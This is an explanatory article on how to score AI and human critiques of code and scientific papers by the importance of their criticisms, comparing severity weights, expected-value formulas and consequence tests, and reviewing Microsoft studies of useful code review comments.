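# Measuring whether AI critiques target what matters rather than trivia

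## Why a correct criticism can still be a poor one

A critic model is an AI model that reviews a piece of work, such as a program, a scientific paper or another model's answer, and writes a critique listing the work's alleged flaws. Accuracy alone, meaning how many of these criticisms are correct, is a poor measure of a critique, because a criticism can be correct and still make no difference to anyone.

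At OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic model called CriticGPT to find errors in computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, they ask which of two critiques of the same faulty program is better. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim. The other contains two minor quibbles, both correct.

Their paper also contains material for an example. A short function should return several separate empty lists, but someone has altered it to return the same list several times, so changing one changes them all. Suppose the first critique describes this bug but wrongly adds that the function crashes when the user requests zero lists. The second critique objects that the function's name is not very descriptive and that the code has no explanatory comment. The second critique makes twice as many correct statements as the first. Yet a programmer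 who follows it will rename the function, add a comment and release code that corrupts data, whereas one who follows the first will waste a minute testing the zero case and then fix the bug.

Counting correct statements misleads because it gives each one the same weight. McAleese and colleagues call the partly incorrect critique only "arguably more useful", and the hedge is fair, because a programmer who believes a false claim may rewrite code that worked. The better critique is the one that leaves the program in the better state for the effort spent. That depends on how much harm the bug would have done and how much the false claim will do, neither of which the count measures.

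### Where critiques come from and who uses them

CriticGPT takes a question and an answer and generates comments, each attached to a quoted passage of the answer. In one published sample, the task was to write a function that opens files only from a folder called "/safedir". The code checked whether a file's location began with those characters. CriticGPT correctly flagged a real security hole, since a similarly named folder such as "/safedir2" would also pass the check. The same critique also included a complaint that the function opens files only for reading, and it ended with the line "These issues must be addressed". McAleese and colleagues concede that the model overstated the severity of its other complaints. A reader who did not know the subject could not have told from the wording which comment to act on first.

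Much of the evidence about criticism comes from software teams, where review is routine. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues review before the team merges it into the main code. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process. The author makes the change on a separate branch of the code and opens a pull request with a title and a summary. Reviewers read the change and leave suggestions, questions and comments on particular lines. They may approve the change, reject it or request revisions. If they request revisions, the author updates the same pull request and another round of review begins. On the hosting platform GitHub, a reviewer similarly submits a general comment, an approval or a request for changes (GitHub, *Pull request reviews*).

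Code reviewers have long used the word "nitpick", or "nit", for a correct criticism of something that makes little or no difference. Google's *How to write code review comments* advises them to mark such a comment "Nit", meaning that the author should technically make the change but that it will not matter much. The labels "Optional" and "FYI" cover ideas that the author may decline or save for later. Without such labels, according to the guide, authors may take every comment as mandatory. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), a plain-language account of CriticGPT, describes nitpicks as "small complaints that are unhelpful". AI assistance may well increase their number. Kamalı and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers with AI help raised more low-severity issues but found no additional high-severity defects.

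In scientific peer review, a journal or conference asks experts to report on a manuscript. Their reports inform the decision to publish and guide the authors' revisions. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, split the reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into individual criticisms. The median human review contained seven criticisms, and the longest contained 72. One reviewer of a physical-sciences paper wanted a figure to include a comparison with a commonly used simulation method, or the text to at least mention that method. AI reviewers are now also used at scale, and the AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence ran one on all 22,977 submissions to its main track.

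Most earlier evaluations of AI reviewers compared their overall scores or verdicts with those of human reviewers. Kim and colleagues consider this test fragile. Two reviews can make the same recommendation but share no criticisms. Human verdicts are also noisy. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference had two committees independently review about a tenth of its submissions, and each time one committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. A match with the human verdict is therefore weak evidence that an AI reviewer's criticisms are worth reading.

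Critic models can also help people supervise AI. Developers train chat models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. The method works only as well as those people can spot mistakes, and OpenAI warned that the mistakes become subtler as the models improve. Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge AI work they could not judge reliably unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes an influential 2022 definition by Bowman and colleagues, which describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the relevant skills. A critic model is among the simplest such aids, since the human judge only has to read the critique next to the answer.

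Trivial criticisms do particular damage when a person needs help finding the flaws in an answer, because that person is also badly placed to tell which of ten alleged flaws deserves attention. It is unclear how much AI developers depend on AI critiques for this help. OpenAI announced in 2024 that it was starting to bring models like CriticGPT into its rating process, while *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

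### Four properties of a single criticism

A good criticism is true, important, supported by evidence, and something the author can act on. More criticisms than one might expect have some of these properties but lack others.

A criticism is correct if the flaw it describes exists in the work, and a false alarm otherwise. A correct criticism is material if resolving it could change a decision about the work or the work's main result. Correctness comes before materiality. Kim and colleagues asked their expert raters about significance only for correct criticisms, and about evidence only for those that were also at least marginally significant. An unfounded accusation of fabricated data gets no credit for how serious it would be if true.

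Evidence lets the author check a criticism. One AI reviewer in the same study criticised a chemistry method because a central calculation could fail when two of its inputs became too similar. It quoted a sentence from the manuscript, the relevant lines of the submitted code and a warning from the software library's documentation. The criticism would have been just as correct without these quotations, but a busy author could have dismissed it.

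*CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, scores the last property on a five-point scale. The lowest-scoring comments leave authors with no idea what to do, while the highest-scoring ones give an explicit action with concrete details. In between, a comment that implies an action but makes clear how to carry it out ranks above an explicit instruction too vague to follow. Reviewers still don't have to supply the fix themselves. Google tells its reviewers that fixing the code is generally the developer's job, and that developers often find a better solution when left to decide.

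Ease of action is a poor measure of a comment's importance. "Rename this function" is very easy to act on but usually trivial, while "This experiment cannot distinguish your explanation from the rival one" may identify a fatal flaw without making clear how to fix it. A scoring rule that rewards comments for being easy to act on will drift towards trivia unless it measures importance separately.

### What a review leaves out and what it wrongly includes

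Some failures belong to the review as a whole and cannot be seen in any single criticism. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two reviewers. One overlooks that a paper lacks a matched baseline, a fair comparison with an existing method. Another alleges data leakage, meaning that test data contaminated the model's training, although the paper documents a clean separation. The first review has an omission, a material flaw that it does not mention, and the remedy is to add a criticism. The second has an overcritique, a serious allegation that stays in the review although the evidence calls for removing or narrowing it.

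Because the remedies are opposite, a developer cannot tell from a single overall error rate which one to apply. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to contain nitpicks and invented problems. A system can thus reduce its omissions and look more thorough by writing more, while giving authors more unfounded criticisms.

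Nitpicks fit neither category neatly, because we can't grade a review that contains only a few of them without knowing what flaws the work has. The review has failed if the work has a fatal flaw, but if the work is sound, its worst fault is that it wastes some time.

Two standard measures express this. Precision is the share of a reviewer's criticisms that count as hits, and recall is the share of the flaws actually present that the reviewer found. Take a paper with four material flaws and a review of ten criticisms, of which eight are correct and two of those eight are material. If every correct criticism counts as a hit, precision is 8 out of 10, or 80%. If only material criticisms count, precision falls to 2 out of 10, or 20%. Recall of the material flaws is 2 out of 4, or 50%. The choice of what to count as a hit decides the two-critiques puzzle as well:

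| Measure | Serious bug plus a false claim | Two correct quibbles |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, any correct criticism counts | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Precision, only material criticisms count | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Recall of the serious bug | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

Recall is harder to measure than precision because it requires a list of flaws, which may not exist. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert bugs so that they knew in advance what a critique should contain. They could not say what balance of precision and recall would be best for training a model, since testing this properly would have required a separate, expensive round of data collection for each balance.

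### Why importance is harder to score than truth

A reader can usually check whether a criticism is true by comparing it with the work. Anyone who doubts the complaint about the shared list can run the function, change one list and look at the others. But how much a criticism matters depends on facts outside the work: what it is for, who will use it and what decision is pending.

A correct criticism can be important in one setting and trivial in another. Suppose a reviewer objects that someone wrote "1.0 mg" instead of "1 mg". In a private notebook, the objection is nitpicking, even if the writer's own convention is "1 mg". On a prescription it is important, because a reader who misses the decimal point could give the patient ten times the intended dose. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP, 2024) lists this notation among those involved in harmful or potentially harmful medication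 errors.

The importance of a criticism of code depends on how the code will be used and when the criticism is made. A poor function name hardly matters in a script that its author will run once and delete. In a public library, the name is hard to change once thousands of other programs use it, so the criticism matters just before release and much less a year later. Accountants faced this problem long ago and defined importance by the effect on the reader. The IFRS Foundation, which oversees international accounting standards, considers information material if omitting, misstating or concealing it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the main users of a company's financial reports.

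If importance depends on so much context, competent judges should disagree about it more than they do about truth. Rater agreement measures how often two judges give the same label. Suppose two judges sort 100 criticisms into material ones and nitpicks, and they agree on 70. If each calls half of them material, they would agree on about 50 by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most agreement possible beyond chance. Here that is (70 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

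Kim and colleagues had pairs of scientists independently rate 908 criticisms. The pairs agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time, but on significance, which arose for 743 of the criticisms, they agreed only 59.9% of the time. Part of this gap arises because the form offered two grades for correctness and three for significance. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was slightly lower for correctness (0.28) than for significance (0.31), because most of the criticisms were correct. If two judges each call 90 of 100 criticisms correct, chance alone yields 82 agreements, so 86 agreements produce a kappa of just 0.22. Kim and colleagues therefore prefer Gwet's AC1, which handles lopsided labels better and was 0.82 for correctness and 0.44 for significance. Significance is probably harder to agree on than correctness, though how much harder depends on the statistic.

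The CriticGPT ratings show the same pattern without the problem of unequal scales, since contractors answered every question on a seven-point scale. They agreed far more on whether a critique had caught a particular known bug than on whether it contained a nitpick. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, but agreed more when the code had a deliberately inserted bug and they had a description of it.

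## Rules for scoring importance

To account for importance, a score can weight each flaw by its severity, estimate how much time a comment saves, or count only criticisms that could change a main conclusion. These rules can rank the same critiques in opposite orders.

Suppose a programmer submits a change that contains one serious bug and ten trivial flaws, such as misspelt code comments. Critic A names the serious bug and also raises one false alarm. Critic B names all ten trivial flaws but misses the bug. Critic C reports nothing. If critics are scored only on the share of their claims that are correct, B gets 100%, A gets 50%, and C has no score because it made no claims.

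### Severity weights

The simplest rule gives each flaw some points according to its severity label, a grade such as minor, major or critical. A critique's score is the share of the available points that it collects:

*score = points for the flaws found ÷ points for all flaws in the work*

If a critical flaw counts 2 points and a minor one 1, the change in the example is worth 12 points. A scores 2/12, B scores 10/12 and C scores 0. Doubling the weight of the serious bug hardly helps, because B finds ten minor flaws. If the bug counts *w* points, A scores *w*/(*w* + 10) and B scores 10/(*w* + 10), so A overtakes B only when *w* exceeds 10. With thirty minor flaws, *w* would have to exceed 30, so for any fixed weight, a critic that finds enough minor flaws can outscore one that finds only the serious bug.

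Many weights in use are too low to put A ahead. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) compared five AI models as code reviewers and counted a critical finding as 4, a high one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. On that scale the bug is worth 4 points and the ten trivial flaws 5, so B still wins. Researchers who grade translations often use steeper scales. *LQM* (2026), a scheme for scoring machine translation, has penalties of 1, 5 and 25 for minor, major and critical errors. With those penalties, the winner depends on how the rater labels the bug. A wins by 25 to 10 if the rater calls it critical, but B wins by 10 to 5 if the rater calls it major.

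It is also hard to say what the weights measure. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues at Google (2021) fixed a minor translation error at 1 point and tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major one. They chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking of translation systems with the ability to tell those systems apart. That is a sensible way to choose a scale for ranking, but it isn't evidence that a major error does five times as much harm to a reader as a minor one. They dropped the grade "critical" because its definition often depends on context and they expected raters to apply it subjectively. They also gave minor punctuation errors a weight of 0.1. If the ten trivial flaws in the example counted 0.1 each, A would win by 5 to 1, so lowering the weight of trivial flaws can work as well as raising the weight of serious ones.

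The choice of weights can change rankings. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (2026) compares five AI interpreting systems with 26 human performances on each of four texts. On one text, a system beat 17 of the 26 when a major error counted as much as three minor ones, but only 11 when it counted as much as ten. Two weaker systems beat almost none of the human performances under any weighting. In code review, Kumar and colleagues measured F1, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 beat the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 on unweighted F1, by 0.365 to 0.343, but Sonnet led by 0.543 to 0.485 with severity weights. Haiku had found more of the flaws, but a larger share of Sonnet's comments were correct.

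Whoever assigns the severity labels must be independent of the critic. Otherwise a critic that overstates its complaints, as CriticGPT did, would raise its own score.

Weighted recall also doesn't penalize false alarms. A critic that listed all eleven flaws along with fifty invented ones would score 12/12. Benchmark developers usually add precision or a penalty to the score. *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI code review, gives recall a weight of 0.40 and precision 0.25, adds some smaller terms, and subtracts 0.25 times the share of fabricated comments. But its formula has no term for severity. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a usefulness rate that likewise counts a valid suggestion the same as a bug found. An elaborate score can therefore still rank B higher.

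### Expected value

A different approach is to ask whether a comment is worth the reader's time. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (December 2025), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues describe a code reviewer that OpenAI trained for its programming agent, Codex. They want the reviewer to make comments that maximise this quantity:

*P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm*

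P(correct) is the probability that the alleged flaw exists, and P(incorrect) is one minus that. The cost saved is the trouble the flaw would have caused if nobody had pointed it out. The cost of checking applies whether or not the flaw exists, since nobody can tell a correct comment from a false alarm without looking. The cost of a false alarm is the further damage a wrong comment does, for instance when the author rewrites code that worked.

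To apply the formula to the three critics, let the serious bug be worth 300 minutes of saved work and each trivial fix 2 minutes. Checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes 10 more. These figures are invented, but they are plausible for a small team. Once we know which comments are correct, each probability is either 1 or 0:

| Critic | Correct comments | False alarms | Net value |
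|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 − 5 = +295 | −5 − 10 = −15 | +280 minutes |
| B | 10 × (2 − 5) = −30 | none | −30 minutes |
| C | none | none | 0 |

Critic B comes last, behind the critic that did nothing, even though all of B's comments are correct, because each one takes 5 minutes to check and saves only 2. Trębacz and colleagues give the similar example of a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook, which may not be worth mentioning.

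If checking took no time and false alarms did no harm, the rule would reduce to severity weights measured in minutes. The serious bug would then weigh 150 times as much as a trivial flaw, far more than on any of the scales above. Counting the time spent checking makes a bigger difference, because a correct comment can then lower the critic's score, which can't happen with positive severity weights alone.

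The formula also tells a critic how sure to be before commenting. A comment breaks even when

*P(correct) = (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)*

The break-even probability for a suspected bug worth 300 minutes is 15/310, or about 5%, so a critic should raise a bug this serious even if the suspicion is probably wrong. For a flaw worth 20 minutes, the break-even probability is 15/30, or 50%. For a trivial flaw worth 2 minutes, it is 15/12, which is more than 100%, so the comment isn't justified even if the critic is certain. A fixed rule such as "comment only when 80% sure" would suppress useful warnings and let nitpicks through.

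Medical researchers reason the same way when they evaluate diagnostic tests. If missing a cancer does four times as much harm as an unnecessary invasive procedure, the patient should have the procedure only if the risk of cancer exceeds 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* uses this example to explain decision curve analysis, a method that lowers a test's score for each false positive by an amount based on the relative harms.

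#### Where the costs come from

The expected-value rule needs four numbers, and some are much easier to obtain than others. A second model can estimate P(correct). *CIVER* (2026) describes a verifier trained on pairs of edits to the same code, where one edit removes the alleged defect and the other changes something unrelated. The verifier's estimate should fall after the first edit and hold steady after the second. *Resolving code review comments with ML* (Frömmgen and Kharatyan, 2023) reports that the time code authors at Google spend addressing review comments grows almost linearly with the number of comments. This gives some support for using a fixed penalty per comment to account for checking time, although the measure also includes the time spent making changes.

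The cost saved is the hardest to estimate because it is the cost of something that did not happen. It also depends on what else would have caught the bug. If an automated test would have blocked the change an hour later, the comment saved an hour at most, however destructive the bug. Trębacz and colleagues publish no values for their costs and call their balance between precision and recall an "opinionated guess", which teams can adjust through written instructions to the reviewer. Medicine has the same difficulty. The radiotherapy paper *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* states that the profit from a true positive and the loss from a false positive are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure.

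One way around this is to check whether the conclusion holds under a range of assumptions. Decision curve analysis does this by calculating a test's net benefit at many thresholds for acting, as *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* explains. In the example, A's review is better than none as long as catching the serious bug is worth more than 20 minutes. B's is better than A's only if each trivial fix is worth more than 33 minutes. So we can tell that A wrote the better review without knowing whether the bug would have wasted five hours or fifty. Rough estimates are often good enough to compare two critics, though perhaps not to decide whether to post a borderline comment.

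The right penalties also depend on who reads the comments. While a model is learning to write code, automated checks grade its output and no person has to read each complaint. If checking takes no one's time, A nets +290 minutes and B nets +20, so B's nitpicks become better than no comments. Trębacz and colleagues accept over-sensitive checkers in training for a related reason, since the priority there is to catch as many mistakes as possible. They accepted somewhat lower recall in the reviewer that people use, in exchange for fewer bad comments. They warn that a single verifier for both jobs could fail at both.

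The formula values each comment in isolation, so it overstates the savings when it credits two comments about the same bug with 600 minutes. False alarms may also do more harm as they accumulate, because an author who has investigated four of them may dismiss a correct fifth comment. Trębacz and colleagues recognise this danger and say that users will bypass a noisy system. But the formula counts a constant 10 minutes per false alarm, which leaves out the loss of trust. It therefore probably overrates critics that raise many false alarms.

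### The consequence test

In science it makes little sense to express the cost of a flaw in minutes. Zhang and colleagues instead classify a criticism by what would follow from resolving it. Their system, EquiReview-R, takes an existing review of a paper and revises it against the evidence. They call a concern major only if resolving it could do at least one of the following:

- change whether a principal claim holds, how far it extends or how well the evidence supports it
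- give readers a substantially different understanding of a central result
- make the main evaluation more or less believable

A moderate concern requires some local analysis or a qualification, and a minor one mainly affects presentation. The test is easy to apply to software, where a serious bug could change the decision to merge but a misspelt comment could not. Unlike a severity weight, the test gives the judge a definite question to answer about the work.

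Zhang and colleagues determine whether a concern is valid before asking whether it is major. If they judged importance first, a critic could score well by making serious accusations at random. Also, resolving a flaw that does not exist cannot change a paper's results. OpenAI's formula similarly accounts for validity by multiplying the cost saved by the probability that the comment is correct.

The word "could" leaves room for disagreement, because a determined reviewer can argue that almost any gap in the method could affect a main claim. The study's two main judges, both AI models, agreed less on materiality (0.52) than on validity (0.74).

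#### Two losses instead of one total

EquiReview-R's score consists of two yes-or-no losses for each paper. The omission loss is 1 if a separate search, with a fixed number of attempts, finds a valid major concern that the review missed. It is also 1 if the system marks the review as finished while a major concern remains unresolved. The overcritique loss is 1 if the review keeps a major allegation that independent judges would remove or substantially narrow.

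Adding omissions and overcritiques together would hide which problem a reviewer has. Suppose one reviewer omits a major flaw in 15 papers out of 100 and overcriticises 5, while another omits a flaw in 5 and overcriticises 15. Both have 20 failures, but the first needs to search harder for flaws and the second needs to check its criticisms. A total also treats an omission and an overcritique as equally bad, which few editors would accept without knowing the case. Zhang and colleagues avoid weighting one error against the other by setting a limit on omissions and then reducing overcritique as far as possible within it.

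EquiReview-R can stop, continue searching or defer to a person. Its developers set a ceiling on omissions but measure them only among the papers on which it stops, so a system could meet the ceiling by never stopping. They therefore also require it to stop on a minimum share of papers.

In the example, B and C each have an omission and no overcritique. The consequence test cannot distinguish ten nitpicks from silence, since neither would change the decision to merge. A has no omission. Whether it has an overcritique depends on its false alarm. If A wrongly warned of a misspelling, it has a clean record and wins outright. If it wrongly alleged a security hole, it has an overcritique where the others have an omission, and the rule does not rank them until someone decides which failure is worse. The rules compare as follows:

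| Rule | Critic A | Critic B | Critic C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 100% | no score |
| Severity weights of 2 and 1 | 2/12 | 10/12 | 0/12 |
| Severity weights of 25 and 1 | 25/35 | 10/35 | 0/35 |
| Expected value | +280 minutes | −30 minutes | 0 |
| Major omission | no | yes | yes |
| Major overcritique | only if the false alarm is serious | no | no |

#### A test based on the actual decision

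Jin (2026), in *What Makes a Good AI Review?*, proposes a stricter test, in which a concern is decisive only if it is a reason to reject the paper. Jin looks at how the area chair, the person who weighs the reviews for a conference, treated each concern after the authors replied. Of 670 concerns from the official reviews of 48 machine-learning papers, only 79 were decisive. This test requires less guesswork than asking what could change, because it relies on a decision someone made.

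Jin's test also counts fewer criticisms as important. If a criticism forces the authors to narrow their principal claim and the conference then accepts the paper, the criticism is major by EquiReview-R's definition but not decisive by Jin's. Many people would call this the most valuable kind of criticism, since it improved the published paper. Jin's test also inherits the area chairs' errors, and Jin acknowledges that some accepted papers may contain genuine grounds for rejection. The test is more useful to an editor deciding whether to accept a paper than to an author trying to improve one.

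### Whether trivial flaws add up

Severity weights assume that trivial flaws add up without limit, whereas the consequence test considers each concern on its own. The standard approach in accounting and auditing, where the word "materiality" comes from, lies between the two. *ISA (UK) 320* (updated September 2025), from the UK's Financial Reporting Council, applies the consequence test to misstatements "individually or in the aggregate". *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), from staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, adds that a percentage threshold alone cannot determine whether a misstatement is material, because even a small one may turn a loss into a profit.

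Translation research offers some evidence on how minor errors accumulate. Gladkoff, Han and Gasova (2025), in *Non-Linear Scoring Model for Translation Quality Evaluation*, asked quality managers at three large companies how many minor errors they would accept in texts of 1 to 20 pages. The managers had to answer by feel, without scaling up from a known limit. The number they tolerated rose roughly logarithmically with length, steeply at first and then more slowly. A rule that allowed the same number of errors on every page overstated their tolerance for long texts by up to 50%. These were answers to hypothetical questions from a few clients, but they suggest that enough minor errors can make a piece of work unacceptable, and that it takes fewer per page in a long text.

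Trivial flaws can therefore matter together when none matters alone, but it is often better to criticize the pattern than the individual instances. Suppose B had replaced its ten comments with one telling the author to run a spellchecker over the change. If the author needs 5 minutes to check that comment and it saves the same 20 minutes of trivial fixes, B's net value rises from −30 to +15.

Adding up scores can also mislead even when each comment is graded sensibly. *A Note on Code Quality Score* (2025) includes instructions for a model that checks alleged code issues. The model gives 0 to incorrect issues, 3 to 7 to minor ones and 8 to 10 to major bugs or security concerns. Adding these scores would give A at most 10 points and B at least 30. It is safer to use such grades to filter comments than to add them up. Showing authors only the issues that score 8 or more would keep A's bug and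 discard everything else.

### Silence on sound work

When a change has no flaws, the right review is empty. Weighted recall is undefined in this case because it divides zero by zero, and a benchmark made up only of flawed work never rewards a critic for staying silent. Under the expected-value rule, with the values in the example, silence on a sound change scores 0, which is the best possible result because every comment would be a false alarm that wastes 15 minutes. Under the consequence test, silence on sound work incurs neither loss.

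The expected-value rule also has a flaw. C gets 0 on the change with the serious bug too, whether it inspected the code and found nothing or never opened the file. Comparing each review with the best possible one fixes this. The best review of the flawed change reports only the serious bug and nets +295 minutes. A falls 15 minutes short of that, C 295 and B 325.

A fair test needs sound work as well as flawed work. Zhang and colleagues include pairs of nearly identical items, one with an inserted issue and one without, so a critic cannot do well by always complaining or always keeping quiet. Jin uses accepted papers for a similar purpose. By Jin's definition, no concern about an accepted paper is decisive, so calling one decisive counts as an error by the AI reviewer. Most of the systems Jin tested presented between 25% and 55% of their concerns about accepted papers as decisive.

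### Whether order should count

A reviewer can lower that percentage just by adding harmless quibbles. If two of six concerns are falsely decisive, the rate is 33%, and adding six quibbles reduces it to 17%. Jin calls this effect concern dilution. To account for it, Jin also scores the few most severe concerns in each review separately, reasoning that readers are most likely to act on these.

*PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) directly scores the order in which a review lists flaws. It gives a critical flaw a weight of 2 and a minor one a weight of 1, then divides each weight by a number that grows slowly with the flaw's position in the review. The score is the total divided by the total for the best possible order, so it is at most 1. The penalty for poor order is mild. A review that lists all ten trivial flaws from the example before the serious bug, which is the worst possible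 order, still scores about 0.88. The score also appears to cover only the flaws that a review found. If so, B would get a perfect 1 for its ten nitpicks, because it had nothing more important to put first. A good score for order therefore means little without a measure of what the review missed.

The expected-value rule suggests that the weight given to comment order should depend on how far down the list authors read. If the author checks all eleven correct comments, the review nets 295 − 30 = +265 minutes in any order. If the author stops after five, the review nets 295 − 12 = +283 minutes with the bug at the top. With the bug at the bottom, the author checks five nitpicks, loses 15 minutes and merges the bug.

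## Records of human code review: which comments help, and whose

Scoring the importance of criticisms requires someone to decide which ones matter, and asking experts is slow and expensive. Code review tools provide cheaper evidence because they store each comment along with what the code's author did next. Researchers can search millions of these comments for signs that they helped. Most of these records predate AI reviewers, so their comments come from people.

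The clearest finding is that code authors act on a larger share of comments from reviewers who already know the file. But authors also act on nitpicks, so this doesn't show that these reviewers raise more criticisms that matter. More limited evidence suggests that knowing the file helps reviewers catch serious flaws, while general experience may mainly reduce false alarms.

### The Microsoft study

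Most later researchers take their definition of a useful comment from *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (Bosu, Greiler and Bird, 2015). Bosu and his colleagues began by interviewing seven Microsoft developers, who each rated 20 to 25 recent review comments on their own code as useful, somewhat useful or not useful. The developers rated almost 69% of the 145 comments at least somewhat useful. They gave the top rating to most comments about functional defects, meaning flaws in what the program does. The comments they rated not useful were mostly false alarms, or remarks such as questions and praise that pointed to no flaw.

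Since 145 ratings are too few to train a classifier, the researchers labelled another 844 comments themselves, guided by the interviews. They then trained a decision tree, a model that sorts items through a series of simple tests. The most important test was whether the author later changed the code next to the comment.

To answer it, the software starts from the lines that the reviewer highlighted when commenting. It tracks those lines through each later version of the file, even if other edits have moved them, and checks whether the author changed anything on them or within one line of them. Bosu and colleagues tried distances of up to ten lines and got the best results with one. A wide window picks up unrelated edits, while a narrow one misses fixes made just beside the comment. Of the comments followed by such a change, 88% were useful, and 78% of all useful comments were followed by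 one. The tree's other inputs included the number of comments in the discussion and whether someone had marked it "Resolved" or "Won't Fix".

To check the tree, five developers rated 125 comments on their own recent changes and called 97 of them useful. The tree classified 105 as useful, including 91 of those 97 and 14 of the 28 that the developers did not find useful. It agreed with the developers on 84% of the comments, compared with 78% for a rule that labels every comment useful. Errors like these do little harm to a comparison between groups of reviewers as long as they are equally common in each group. Bosu and colleagues saw no reason to doubt that they were, but had no evidence for it.

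They then applied the tree to about 1.5 million comments from five Microsoft projects. It classed 65.5% as useful, ranging from 63% for the email server Exchange to 69% for the cloud platform Azure.

### Whose comments led to changes

Having reviewed the same file before made by far the largest difference. Depending on the project, 32% to 37% of comments from first-time reviewers of a file were useful, compared with 65% to 71% from people who had reviewed it before. The share rose until about five earlier reviews, then levelled off between 70% and 80%. Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, report the same pattern at Microsoft, where the useful share was 33% for reviewers new to a part of the code, rose to about 67% by their third review of it, and reached the project's long-term average by the fourth.

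Other kinds of experience mattered less, as the usefulness rates from Bosu and colleagues show:

| Project | Never edited the file / edited it before | New hire / after first year | Same team as author / other team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 66% / 74% | 60% / 66% | 68.0% / 69.4% |
| Bing | 60% / 71% | 62% / 67% | 67.8% / 68.6% |
| Visual Studio | 66% / 70% | 60% / 70% | 66.0% / 69.1% |
| Office | 67% / 72% | 60% / 68% | 66.7% / 66.9% |
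| Exchange | 62% / 63% | no steady trend | 62.5% / 63.7% |

A reviewer who had edited a file ten times did no better than one who had edited it once. Many teams let new developers review code before letting them change it. Someone making a first edit has therefore probably reviewed the file already, which may be why editing added so little. The benefit of tenure came almost entirely in the first year. Reviewers from outside the author's team did slightly better than those on it, but the difference was very small.

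These reviewers were not assigned at random. If teams stop asking people for reviews when their comments don't help, repeat reviewers will look better than newcomers even if no one learns anything. But teams would have to drop a large share of reviewers to double the rate of helpful comments within a few reviews, so learning probably explains much of the rise.

Bosu and colleagues suggest that newcomers score badly because they ask questions to understand the code and report problems based on wrong assumptions, neither of which leads to a change. Nitpicking isn't part of this explanation and couldn't be, because under the study's definition a newcomer who made only correct remarks about spacing would have scored very well.

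### What "useful" meant

The seven developers disagreed about whether nitpicks on things such as indentation, naming and typos were useful or only somewhat useful. After discussing it with them, Bosu and colleagues counted nitpicks as useful because they help with long-term maintenance and often led to changes. The words "nit" and "space" were then at least twice as likely to appear in useful comments as in comments that were not useful. The reverse was true of "why", "fail" and "test".

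A reviewer who made nine nitpicks, all of which the author fixed, and asked one question would have a usefulness rate of 90%. A reviewer who asked five questions, raised four false alarms and pointed out a security hole would have a rate of 10%, despite being the only one of the two to make a material criticism. The Microsoft study therefore shows that experience with a file raises the share of comments acted on, but not that it raises the share that matter.

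The signal may even be biased against important comments. An author fixes a typo on the line the reviewer commented on, but a comment about a flawed design may lead the author to rewrite a different file, postpone the work or abandon the change. Bosu and colleagues do not report whether the 22% of useful comments that the signal missed were more serious than the ones it caught.

Ahmed and Eisty describe how later studies kept or adapted the definition in *Exploring the Advances in Identifying Useful Code Review Comments* (2023). For *Predicting Usefulness of Code Review Comments using Textual Features and Developer Experience* (2018), Rahman and colleagues labelled 1,116 comments from a software company, counting a comment as useful if it triggered a change within ten lines. Useful comments shared more vocabulary with the changed code and mentioned more of its elements, such as function names,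 and the reviewers who wrote them were generally more experienced. A model using such features predicted usefulness with 66% accuracy, compared with about 56% for always guessing "useful".

Researchers can predict whether a review comment will be labelled useful without looking at the code. In *Hold On! Is My Feedback Useful?*, Ahmed and Eisty (2025) used only the text of the comments in three existing datasets. Their best methods were the language model GPT-4o and a "bag of words", which counts the words in a comment and ignores their order. Without the code, these methods cannot check whether an alleged flaw exists or how much harm it would do. The word counts were competitive with GPT-4o, which suggests that the usefulness labels depend heavily on the kind of comment, such as a request or a question.

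The share of useful comments varies with the definition:

| Study | What made a comment useful | Share useful |
|---|---|---|
| Bosu and colleagues, interviews | The author rated it at least somewhat useful | 69% |
| Bosu and colleagues, full records | The decision tree classed it as useful | 65.5% |
| Rahman and colleagues | It triggered a change within ten lines | 55.5% |
| Turzo and Bosu | The author acknowledged it, acted on it or deferred it | 77% |
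| Ahmed and Eisty (2026) | A model trained on earlier labels predicted it | 67–94% |

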